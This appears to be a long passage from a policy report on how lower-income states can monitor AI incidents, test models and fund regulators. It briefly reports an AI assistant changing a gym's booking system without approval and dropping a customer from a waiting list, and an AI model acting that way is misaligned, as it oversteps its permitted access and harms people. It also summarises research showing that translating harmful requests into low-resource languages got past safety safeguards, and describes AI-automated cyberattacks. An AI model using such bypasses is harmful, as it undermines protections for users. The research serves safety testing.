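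Sorting reports by urgency matters as much as having enough staff. If the office handles reports in order of arrival, one that comes on the last day of the surge waits 67 days, even if it concerns a hospital whose systems are still under attack. An official who spends five minutes on each new report could pick that one out the same afternoon, and at 52 reports a day this takes a little over four hours. Small countries could manage this, provided the form is designed to collect the information needed to identify urgent cases.

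The choice of what to report also affects a regulator's workload. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident as an event with consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. That definition produces few reports and might exclude the Philadelphia tip. Including near misses and breaches of a model's limits would bring in many more reports, most of them trivial, but those are the events that give warning before anyone gets hurt. A regulator with four analysts has reason to prefer the narrow definition, so weak capacity can affect what the rule covers as well as how it is enforced.

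### Warning other governments

The most effective warning of 2026 was a company's public announcement. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which led Anthropic to search its own records two days later. OpenAI's wider review after the same incident found the Australian breaches.

Governments can respond quickly once they know about an incident. On 10 August ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), published a notice about it the next day. By 12 August OpenAI had a record of a far more serious incident in a government system, but the directorate did not hear about it for another month.

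Within the EU, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident with a high-risk system will have to pass it to the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. No such duty exists between continents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who adopts the format. It helps countries describe incidents in the same way, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to send anything. Tanner and colleagues report that incident sharing was among the main AI subjects at the G7 summit in June 2026. Qiao and colleagues still count cross-border exchange of risk information and joint exercises among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries they assessed.

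Even with a shared reporting form, confidentiality makes it harder for governments to act on incident reports. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An official in Nairobi whose ministry runs similar software could not tell from that report whether to check for the same flaw. A useful warning would have to go privately to an office that Anthropic or Washington trusted to keep it secret and that had someone able to test the ministry's server.

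## Monitoring AI systems in use

An official in Nairobi who receives a confidential warning about a faulty model can act on it only if somebody knows which Kenyan organisations use that model. Companies train the largest models in a few countries, but businesses everywhere buy access to them, resell it, build products on it or run their own copies. Boechat's *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (2026) reports that 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, against 16.2 per cent in the Global South. If four in five working-age people live in the South, about 69 per cent of working-age users live there. Most governments therefore have little role in monitoring chips, but all have AI systems in use to oversee.

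### What an authority would have to know

To monitor a chatbot that advises nurses in rural clinics, the health regulator would have to know that clinics use it, who supplies it, and which version of which model it runs on. It would also need to know the safeguards, such as whether the chatbot refers questions about children's doses to a doctor, and how the chatbot answers the nurses who use it, some of whom type a mixture of Kiswahili and English.

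Finding out which systems are in use is mostly clerical work. A government can add a question about AI to its tender forms, and a banking or health regulator can add the same question to the yearly return it already collects. The answers go out of date quickly because a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the product's name, so the form has to require suppliers to report such changes.

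Rich countries have not finished this work either. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83 per cent of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment. At least 44 per cent therefore have such a body but no such requirement. Most of them can afford the staff, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

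Someone has to test an AI system or read the records of its use to find out how it behaves locally, because a regulator cannot learn this from a form. Access to those records depends on how the model reached the country.

### Three routes from developer to user

| Route | Who holds the records of use | What the national authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| A service run by a foreign company | The foreign company | Try the service as any customer could, and ask for records |
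| A local product built on a foreign model | The local company, and the developer for its part | Order the local company to keep records and hand them over |
| An open-weight model on local machines | Whoever runs the model, if they keep records | Question known operators, and examine the model itself |

When a clerk pastes a citizen's file into a foreign chatbot, the conversation ends up on servers abroad. The ministry's internet provider can see that the ministry's computers connect to the service, but encryption hides what the clerk wrote. The ministry can question its own staff or block the site, but to get the records, the government needs the company's consent or another government's help. If access is resold, even the developer may know only the reseller and not the people who use the account.

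If a Kenyan firm builds the clinic chatbot on a foreign model, every question passes through the firm's computers. The regulator can order the firm to keep the questions and answers for a year, and can fine or close it if it refuses. The regulator has to give this order in advance, since the firm may not otherwise keep logs. The logs could show that the chatbot gave nurses wrong doses, but the regulator would still need the foreign developer's records to trace the error to the underlying model.

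Open weights make a model easier for an authority to examine but make its use harder to monitor. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server sends no data abroad. The authority can ask the hospital for its records, but a fraudster running the same model will not provide any. The authority can, however, download the model, keep that version, examine its internal workings and repeat a test a year later. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that evaluators who reach a model only through a company's service depend on that company's terms, and that seeing only the inputs and outputs is not enough for many rigorous audits.

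A government's own purchases therefore affect what its regulator can inspect. In a November 2026 brief, the UN's scientific panel on AI told countries they can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). It added that countries can get language models that work well at modest cost by adapting open models with rented compute and carefully chosen local data. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the usual choice less hopefully, as one between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. A ministry that chooses the open-weight model gets a system its regulator can inspect, but must maintain it itself.

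### Safety tests in other languages

Developers test their models mostly in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes the UN panel's findings on low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training, however many people speak them. The panel found large gaps in how well AI performs in many of these languages, and safeguards that are easier to bypass in some of them.

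The best-known figure comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), who found that unsafe requests got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1 per cent of the time in English but 79 per cent of the time when translated into low-resource languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts this result and one by Deng and colleagues (2024), who found that a model was about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user had no bad intent.

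Government testers found a much smaller gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which the international network of safety institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with native speakers checking the answers. For both models, the share of acceptable answers in the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

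The two results are compatible because the 79 per cent figure comes from a deliberate attack on one older model, while the institutes mixed attacks with ordinary and harmless requests. The institutes' estimate is also rough, because they used a single run in most languages and few annotators.

A Nigerian case shows why a low rate of harmful answers can mislead. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), native speakers scored several models' answers to hostile requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The models' rejection rates were as high as 69 per cent in English and as low as zero in Yoruba. In many cases the model had not understood the request, so its answer was useless to an attacker. For GPT-4o Mini, the rate of successful attacks was still 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English.

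Better language skills could therefore make a model more dangerous. Suppose it understands 40 of 100 harmful requests in Yoruba and gives harmful help with half of those, or 20. If the next version understands 90 and its safeguards stay the same, it will help with 45. An authority that approved the first version because it helped with only 20 requests would have missed the weakness in its safeguards that the second version exposed.

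Labelling errors could explain much of the disagreement between languages reported in *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a study of AI safety in South Asian languages. The study put 500 requests to ten models in each of twelve languages, using translations by native speakers. A request received the same safety label in every language only 12.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and in a check of 3,000 answers its agreement with human annotators was moderate, at a kappa of 0.64 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). Given the mix of labels in the study, that means it matched the annotators on roughly three answers in four. Even if each of the twelve labels independently matched the same verdict 84 per cent of the time, all twelve would match it on only about 12 per cent of requests (0.84¹²).

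The differences between models in the same study were large and easier to trust. Qwen1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, gave unsafe answers 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for GPT-4o Mini. A regulator with little time to assess a local product may find it more useful to ask which model it runs on than to test it.

Another small test, with weaker checking, also found a gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 75 requests in English and the same requests in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the other languages. Software did the translating and labelling. The highest rate, 24 per cent for one group of requests in Yoruba, comes from six answers labelled unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker checked.

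Most of the models in these studies are at least a year older than the best models of late 2026, and the newer models may have narrowed the gap. But local firms with small budgets have reason to choose cheaper and older models, especially for low-resource languages. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* estimates that using AI in such a language can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent use in English.

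### Test sets by native speakers

The UN panel recommends that countries develop their own test sets with native speakers. Translating existing tests is not enough. Vij and colleagues found that English names left in translated requests weakened the tests, and they concluded that testers should adapt requests to each language and culture. *AfriGuard* (2026) adds that the standard categories of harm may not suit African societies at all. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give an example from India, where the question of whether Brahmins are superior to other castes was labeled "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

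Basic testing takes little work. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers, 300 questions have a 95 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Writing the questions takes 75 hours at 15 minutes each, and having two native speakers read every answer for three minutes each takes another 30. The total is under three weeks' work for one person. Covering ten languages would take one person about half a year, and each new version of the chatbot would need another 300 hours of reading. A dozen officials could manage this for a few important products, but not for every product.

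Contributing to joint tests does not give a country the ability to run them. Adan and colleagues examined all three published joint exercises of the network of AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute began by annotating answers and later designed tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no published record of it running a model. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and only Australia and Japan ran additional tests.

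Adan and colleagues distinguish the authority to decide what to test from control over the computers, money and model access needed for testing. In twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who had this authority but did not control the resources never became more than partly independent. The study found a similar division of work among the network's rich members, where the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's position may therefore be partly due to how the network organises its exercises, as well as to Kenya's small budget. The study uses published documents, so it may miss abilities that Kenya has not documented.

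### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Monitoring a country's declared AI systems will not reveal criminals who use AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers take software that security teams wrote to test their own defences and connect it to a cheap open model or to access bought from an illegal reseller. The AI agent then searches a network exhaustively, learns immediately from failed attempts and costs little to run.

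On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-automated cyber campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. (A presidential order now requires American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) One automated AI tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission. The American cybersecurity agency CISA says it has responded to "numerous" attacks using automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

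None of the three agencies has published a count, so the size of the rise is unknown. The NCSC's warnings about AI may also have made victims more likely to suspect AI was involved. Still, agencies in two countries report the same pattern, and the rise in breach reports to Japan's privacy regulator began at about the same time.

The attackers have found no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC says that good ordinary practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that current tools are noisy and easy to detect. The FBI's list of signs includes sudden bursts of traffic, accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the text a program sends to identify itself. An administrator who keeps and reads logs can find these signs without knowing anything about language models, though attackers can disguise the identifying text.

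Automated attacks matter most to organisations that criminals used to consider too unimportant to attack. Suppose that one organisation in a hundred has left a password or key exposed. A criminal who can examine 20 organisations a month will find one about every five months, and will look first at rich targets. A program that examines 20,000 a month will find 200, and can include a district health office in a poor country as easily as a bank in London.

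A break-in at that office can harm other countries. The attacker can use the office's server to hide where the next attack comes from. Stolen credentials may give access to the systems of a donor, a supplier or a neighbouring government, and the FBI singles out partner and supplier systems as a point of exposure. But a bank that patches its software protects itself even if the health office does not, so defence is not a pure weakest-link good like smallpox eradication. Other states have a reason to help the health office, but a weaker one than they had to pay for vaccination in the last countries with smallpox.

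Developers' release decisions can also spread the risk. A company might release an open-weight model because American and European defenders can cope with its hacking capabilities, but the model then becomes available everywhere. Countries without skilled administrators would face the same attackers with much less protection, and their regulators could not withdraw the model.

### The leverage of states where AI is used

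Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that countries without AI developers still have some power, because they can enforce their own rules on their businesses that deploy models trained by others. They call these countries "deployer states".

Hacker and colleagues argue that a government can fine a local company without another country's help. They also expect many competing firms to build AI products, as in ordinary software, because adapting a model costs far less than training one. No single firm would then be powerful enough to resist the regulator, and each would have reason to report a rival that saved money by breaking the rules. Regulators would also face less competition for staff, since the work needs people who understand applications rather than the scarce specialists who train frontier models.

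Local companies can in turn put pressure on developers. Hacker and colleagues think these companies want stricter rules for developers, because these would give them better-tested products and a way to share liability. A health regulator could give the Kenyan firm more reason to want this by making it answerable for its chatbot's mistakes. The firm would then want a contract that requires the developer to give notice before changing the model, supply test results in Kiswahili and help investigate errors.

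Whether the developer agrees depends on the customer's size. A health ministry buying for every clinic in the country can negotiate, while a firm that spends a few thousand dollars a month has to accept the standard terms or move to another model. Hacker and colleagues suggest that states use their purchasing power this way, though they are not certain it would work.

Hacker and colleagues' optimism depends on a market that may not develop. If developers sell finished assistants directly to clinics and banks, there will be no local firm in between, and the authority will have to deal with a foreign company and will have no records. Competition for staff, even if milder than for frontier specialists, may also be too strong for a ministry that pays civil service salaries. Hacker and colleagues list better-funded agencies and courts among the conditions for success.

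Weak state capacity is probably the binding constraint on monitoring local AI products. The records are in the country and national law applies to them. The government still needs a record-keeping rule, a few inspectors and a test set, which it could supply with modest outside help. More inspectors would help much less with foreign services, which the authority lacks access to, or with criminals running open-weight models, whom it cannot identify.

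Hacker and colleagues recommend that deployer states act together through international standards to influence developers directly. Most standards bodies give each national member one vote, and the EU's AI Act presumes that companies following recognised standards comply with the law. Chatham House reports a similar proposal from Costa Rica for common terms, comparable risk categories and multilingual testing methods by 2027, but concedes that such efforts cannot bind the United States or China. Kenya's vote on how to test models in low-resource languages would count as much as Germany's, but drafting a standard takes years of technical meetings, and Kenya would have to keep sending someone able to argue over the details.

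## Assistance that builds national capacity

Kenya could ask other countries to help pay for such a delegate, and for the inspectors and test sets its regulator needs at home. International bodies have given this kind of help in other fields for decades. The IAEA's COMPASS programme helps national authorities account for nuclear material. Health action plans set out how a country will fill the gaps that external evaluators found. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines.

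| Programme | Who diagnoses | Who pays | What the country gets | How anyone checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | An IAEA mission, with the state's officials | Governments that volunteer | Help with laws, training, software and equipment | The IAEA's own quarterly review of each workplan |
| Health action plans | External evaluators, then national workshops | The state and its donors | A costed plan and whatever activities find funding | Mostly the state's own scores |
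| Multilateral Fund | The state, through a survey of the chemicals it uses | Rich member states, on a fixed scale | Salaries for a small office, new equipment for factories, training | Yearly consumption figures and independent verification |
| ICAO audits | ICAO's auditors | ICAO for the audit, the state for most repairs | A list of faults to correct | Further audits, and other governments' decisions about flights |

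### COMPASS

The IAEA launched COMPASS in 2020 because many states needed longer and more individual help than training courses could give. The IAEA's *Progress brief* on the first year of the 2024–2026 cycle describes the steps. An advisory mission works with national officials to examine the state's laws, accounting for nuclear material, trade controls, information systems, inspections and staffing. The IAEA and the government turn the findings into a workplan with dates and performance indicators. The IAEA then looks for up to three partner governments that have solved similar problems and can lend experts.

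Seven states took part in the programme's pilot phase, and Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined in January 2024. The IAEA counted 18 countries and the European Commission as partners, but only nine countries had given money to the current cycle. The IAEA warns that the programme cannot last without more contributions.

Diagnosis alone took much of the first year. Bolivia's mission finished in March 2025, 14 months after the cycle began. The IAEA delivered 16 activities in 2024, and about half appear to have been launch events and meetings with individual governments. The others included workshops on Bangladeshi regulations and Ghanaian procedures, and a mock inspection at Bangladesh's Rooppur nuclear power plant.

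The IAEA's reported results are mostly counts of this kind. Its web page on the pilot, *COMPASS*, gives a total of 96 activities. The pilot also led to new laws, regulations or procedures in all seven states. This result is more useful, because an inspector without legal authority can do little. But the IAEA has not published figures showing whether those states' reports now arrive sooner or contain fewer mistakes. It receives every report, so it could compare the seven states with similar ones that got no help. With seven volunteers, the comparison would detect only a large improvement.

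The agency knows it lacks such a measure. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the 17 abilities for which it most needs outside support, including the ability to strengthen national systems and "monitor and measure progress". Its ordinary training also reaches few people in each state. According to the IAEA, it trained about 360 people from 147 states in the year to June 2025, an average of between two and three per state.

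### Sierra Leone's health plan

Sierra Leone had more recorded Ebola cases than any other country in the West African epidemic, and in 2016 it became the sixth country to volunteer for an external evaluation. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helped it turn the evaluators' advice into a five-year plan. Njuguna, Vandi and colleagues (2023) describe how the plan was implemented in *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. Most of them work for WHO or Sierra Leone's ministries, so they are assessing a process that their own organisations ran.

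The plan contained more than 900 detailed activities and would have cost US$291 million, or about US$7 per person a year. Officials could not do all of this, so they held a workshop around January each year to choose three or four activities in each of 19 technical areas. For each indicator, they compared the country's level with the requirements for the next level and picked activities that would close the gap. They chose 52 activities in 2019 and 73 in 2022. The four-year total was 259, less than a third of the original list, and it included some unfinished tasks carried over from the year before.

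Sierra Leonean officials scored their own country on the external evaluation's questions, and the score for human health rose from 44 per cent in 2018 to 57 per cent in 2020. It fell to 51 per cent in 2021, when the country switched to a stricter edition of the questions, so it is unclear whether capacity improved that year. Some real improvement before then is likely, because officials who overrated themselves by the same amount each year would not produce a 13-point rise. But officials had chosen the activities to raise these scores, so the scores would have risen even if the activities did little to improve outbreak response. An external evaluation in 2020 would have been a much better check.

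The plan had no central fund. WHO paid for most of the yearly assessments and quarterly reviews, and the official in charge of each technical area had to find money for everything else. Areas without strong donors, including food safety, chemical accidents and radiation emergencies, fell behind. If a government added AI incidents to such a plan, progress on them would also depend on finding an interested donor.

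Other African countries also had plans without enough money. *Spatial and temporal distribution of infectious disease epidemics*, a study of the WHO African region, reports costs for 30 plans, ranging from about US$7 million in Eswatini to US$700 million in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The region would need at least US$2.5 billion a year, and most countries had not raised their share. *From continental strategy to country implementation* (2026) found that all 12 African health financing strategies it reviewed made health security a priority, but only three specified a budget for it. Outsiders can rarely see what a plan would buy. *An incomplete picture* (Weets, Eaneff and Katz, 2024) found that only nine of the 82 countries with completed plans had published itemised costs.

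Uganda's experience suggests that money was not the only obstacle. *Contribution of the one health approach to strengthening health security in Uganda* tracked 96 activities over the first 14 months of the country's plan. About 35 had full funding and 22 had none, but officials had completed fewer than one in ten of the 96. The period was short, and COVID-19 arrived during it, taking up the same staff's time.

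### The Pandemic Fund

Governments created the Pandemic Fund in 2022, with the World Bank as host, partly to pay for such plans. The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports that its board granted US$499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, bringing the total to 67 projects in 128 countries. It expects these grants to bring in over US$4 billion more from governments and international partners, or about eight dollars for each dollar granted, though some of that money would probably have gone to health anyway.

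Requests have totalled more than six times the money available. Sub-Saharan Africa has received 44 per cent of all grants. The same share of the latest round would be about US$220 million, less than a tenth of the African region's estimated needs for one year.

Countries with the weakest administrations may lose competitive grants to better-organised ones, because writing a good proposal takes capacity. The Pandemic Fund has responded with a separate round for high-risk countries that it had not yet supported, many of them fragile states. It set aside an amount for each country in advance and lets governments apply at any time within a year. An AI fund that awarded money only by competition would have the same problem.

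The Pandemic Fund measures its results mainly by output. It reports, for example, that more than 12,000 health facilities have stronger surveillance and diagnostics, though it adds in a footnote that its results are a sample from some of its projects. "Stronger" could mean anything from a new laboratory to a new reporting form, and the figure doesn't show whether those facilities now detect outbreaks earlier. Most first-round projects were only halfway through when the Fund collected the data, so it may have better evidence in a few years.

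The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations added a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, meant to analyse countries' needs, match them with existing funding and encourage voluntary contributions. The amendments did not oblige rich states to pay a fixed amount into it. *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties’ Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026) reports that its terms of reference were still a draft at the end of August.

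*Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*, an analysis of the 2026 Ebola outbreak in East Africa, recommends that governments there put their own money into preparedness and tie it to results that outsiders can verify. Its examples include paid surveillance posts, stocks of protective equipment and a yearly simulation exercise. Most of these are inputs rather than results, but an inspector can at least check whether a post is filled.

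### Ozone units

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliges its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries were reluctant to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. Rich members contribute in proportion to their UN dues, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 is US$965 million. A committee with seven members from rich countries and seven from developing ones decides how to spend it.

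The Fund also pays for a national ozone unit in more than 140 developing countries. The unit, usually a few people in the environment ministry, issues import licences, trains customs officers and refrigeration technicians, and reports yearly figures. The Fund has renewed these grants for three decades, and since 2022 even the smallest countries have been able to receive at least US$60,000 a year. COMPASS, by contrast, leaves participating states to pay their own staff.

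The unit's main task is simple enough for a small office:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Most developing countries never produced these chemicals, so they could work out their consumption from customs records alone. A country that imports advanced chips but makes none is in much the same position.

The Fund pays for larger phase-out programmes in instalments. Before each new instalment, an independent verifier must confirm that the country's consumption stayed below the agreed ceiling, and the Fund can cut the payment if it did not. Donors therefore know how many tonnes the country has cut from its consumption, as well as how many workshops it held.

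By 2010 developing countries had officially ended ordinary production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and worldwide the treaty's members have eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. The Fund was only one cause, since chemical companies had developed substitutes that they wanted to sell and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. But an office without paid staff probably could not have run an import licensing system, and few governments had anyone doing this work before the Fund paid for it.

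National figures still left out a large violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature*, using atmospheric measurements, that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later a team led by Matthew Rigby traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. China had a much stronger administration than most countries with ozone units, and emissions fell after it tightened enforcement. Scientists found the violation because air samples from distant stations do not depend on national reports. AI regulators have no comparable measurement for most kinds of incident.

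### Aviation audits

ICAO began mandatory safety audits in 1999. Its auditors examine eight elements of a state's safety supervision: the basic law, detailed regulations, the organisation of the authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, continuing inspections, and the correction of faults. They ask several hundred questions, and the state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

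The auditors ask about inspections as well as laws, so their audits, unlike the resolution 1540 matrices, can reveal a state with good laws whose inspectors do not visit its airlines.

ICAO can publish a serious fault, and other governments act on it, although ICAO itself cannot ground an airline. Thai airlines faced restrictions in three countries after an audit in early 2015 found faults in how Thailand licensed them. Japan and South Korea stopped them from adding flights. ICAO published a significant safety concern that June. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration, which makes its own assessments using ICAO's standards, lowered Thailand's rating, so Thai airlines could not start new services to the United States.

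Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority within months and began to recheck its airlines' certificates. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the United States did not restore its higher rating until April 2025. The government found money and changed the law quickly once airlines and tourism were at risk, so a lack of will had been at least part of the problem. The long wait for the American rating suggests that the government also lacked capacity, since training enough inspectors takes years.

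Accident figures are a poor test of whether audits save lives, because accidents are rare. A country with 100,000 flights a year and three accidents per million flights would expect three accidents in ten years. If better supervision halved the risk, it would expect one or two, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Analysts can compare large groups of countries, but those with good aviation authorities also tend to have newer aircraft and better airports.

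Commercial pressure also works only on countries with something to lose. A state without an international airline can ignore a bad aviation audit for years. In AI, the pressure would be strongest on countries that import many advanced chips. Regular audits of their customs and licensing offices would help Washington distinguish governments that tolerate smuggling from those that cannot stop it. For a country that only buys access to chatbots, it is harder to think of a penalty that would not mainly hurt its own users.

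### Copied institutions

In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock explain why aid so often produces agencies that do not work. They call the pattern isomorphic mimicry, a term from biology, where some harmless snakes avoid predators by looking like venomous ones. Similarly, a government can win money and approval by creating an agency that looks like a successful one elsewhere. Donors can easily confirm that the agency exists, but finding out whether it does its job takes much longer. The government has already received its reward, so it gains little from making the agency work. Uganda, for example, received near-perfect marks from the watchdog Global Integrity for its anti-corruption laws and much lower ones for applying them.

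Andrews and his co-authors also warn about premature load bearing, in which reformers give a new agency all the duties of a mature one at once. The agency fails, and its staff learn to produce paperwork that hides the failure. Bangladesh's plan for seven AI regulators carries this risk, and Chowdhury and Das make a version of the same argument when they complain about copied European rules.

Their alternative starts from a problem that local officials want to solve. Officials try a small change, check soon whether it helped, and extend what works. A health ministry might begin with wrong doses from one clinic chatbot, rather than copy a whole AI act and look for uses for it. While fixing the doses, it might discover that it needs a rule on keeping records.

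This advice is harder to follow in an international regime. Donors want to know what they are paying for, but the results of an experiment cannot be known in advance. States also need some common forms, because a secretariat cannot compare incident reports if every country designs its own.

Copying sometimes works. National ozone units are much alike across countries, and most have done their job. They had a narrow task, a steady salary budget and a result that others could measure in tonnes. An AI authority could also have a narrow task and a steady salary budget. To make its results measurable, a donor could pay for regular mock incidents, like the mock alert for a health focal point, and compare response times from year to year.

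### What is on offer for AI

Most AI assistance in 2026 is meant to get people to use AI. Kumar's blog post for the United Nations University, *From an AI Revolution to Resolution*, divides the capacity shortage into four parts: infrastructure, public understanding of AI, scientific talent, and knowledge among policymakers. She considers policymakers' knowledge the most crucial, but funders have given it much less attention than the other three.

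| Offer | Scale | Help with using AI | Help with regulating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN network of capacity-building centres | Centres nominated by 14 countries in February 2026 | Courses and shared expertise | Some help with national strategies |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states in July 2026 | Technology and training for developing countries | Governance is a stated aim, without details |
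| AI 10 Billion | US$1 billion a year sought for ten years | Farming, payments, factories and clinics | None announced |
| Training for African officials | A free programme launched in September 2026 | Understanding and using AI at work | None announced |
| Global Fund on AI | Proposed, not created | Computing infrastructure | Undecided |

Saudi Arabia and Kenya proposed the UN network. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that its members fill in "offer sheets" listing the services they can provide to others. Its best-documented result comes from a Saudi centre that teaches women about AI. The centre reports that 29,000 women registered and 6,000 finished the 26-hour course in a year. Its stated completion rate of 89 per cent must exclude most of those who registered, because 6,000 is only 21 per cent of 29,000. More than 300 women in Kenya's foreign ministry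 have taken a version of the course, which normally ends with a Microsoft certificate. The course may make them better at their jobs, but it does not prepare them to examine a developer's logs.

China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". It now has 38 founding members, according to a Chinese government statement reported in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). When the organisation was set up, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided equally among 130 developing countries, that is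 about eight places a year for each. The organisation has not started operating, so nobody can yet judge whether its courses will cover inspection and testing.

The largest plan is the AI 10 Billion initiative of the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme, which will begin in five countries and reach 20 by the end of 2027. UNDP (2026) presents it as a way to raise productivity and expects it to contribute to 25 million jobs. Its funding is a target that depends on governments, development banks and private investors. Its examples of AI use include clinical decision support in health centres, the kind of product a health regulator would need to test. The bank also supports a programme with UNDP, Google and the learning company Apolitical to help public officials understand and use AI (allAfrica, *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training*, 2026).

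A UN advisory body proposed the Global Fund, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2024. Mills notes in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026) that only the fund does not exist yet. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for the fund to help pay for infrastructure. It also asks for institutions that can test and verify AI systems, and for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes".

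The two kinds of spending overlap a little. A testing team could use part of a publicly funded computing centre, and an official who uses chatbots every day will better understand how they fail. But neither helps much if the regulator has no staff and no power to demand records. Spending on use also adds to the regulator's work, because each new clinic or payment system brings another product to oversee. Development banks have a reason to prefer spending on use, since a regulator earns no money to repay a loan.

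### What a minimal AI unit would cost

Nobody seems to have published a standard budget for a national AI authority in a poorer country. The following estimate is for a 12-person unit that oversees local AI products, receives incident reports and answers messages from abroad. Its staff would be a head, two lawyers, four analysts, two inspectors, two testers and one official for international contacts. The unit would test five important products in ten languages, using 300 questions per product in each language, and repeat the tests once after an update.

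| Item | Assumption | Cost per year (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 12 people at $30,000, including pension and taxes | 360,000 |
| Weekend and night duty | Allowances for a rota | 20,000 |
| Office, equipment and travel | A quarter of salaries | 90,000 |
| Native-speaker testers | 6,750 hours at $10 | 67,500 |
| Model access and rented computing | Fixed sum | 50,000 |
| Outside lawyers and security specialists | Fixed sum | 60,000 |
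| **Total** | | **647,500** |

At the rates in the earlier chatbot example, testing five products in ten languages takes 3,750 hours of writing questions and, with two rounds of tests, 3,000 hours of reading. The unit could reuse most of the questions in later years.

Pay is the least certain item. A salary of US$30,000 is more than ten times Bangladesh's average income, but an analyst who can read a model's logs might earn several times as much from a foreign company. The unit would cost about US$1 million a year with salaries of US$60,000 and about US$400,000 with salaries of US$10,000, though staff turnover would probably be high at the lower salary. Many governments cannot legally pay one office so much more than the rest of the civil service, and donors cannot change that without the government's agreement.

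Even so, the sums are small beside the money governments and banks want to spend on using AI. Units in all 20 countries of the AI 10 Billion initiative would cost about US$13 million a year, or 1.3 per cent of its yearly target. A hundred units would cost US$65 million, about a fifth of the Multilateral Fund's yearly budget. By 2023 Rwanda had raised enough for its AI policy to run such a unit for almost two years, yet its Responsible AI Office had not opened by April 2026. The donors may have reserved the money for other parts of the policy, or the government may have had other priorities, but cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

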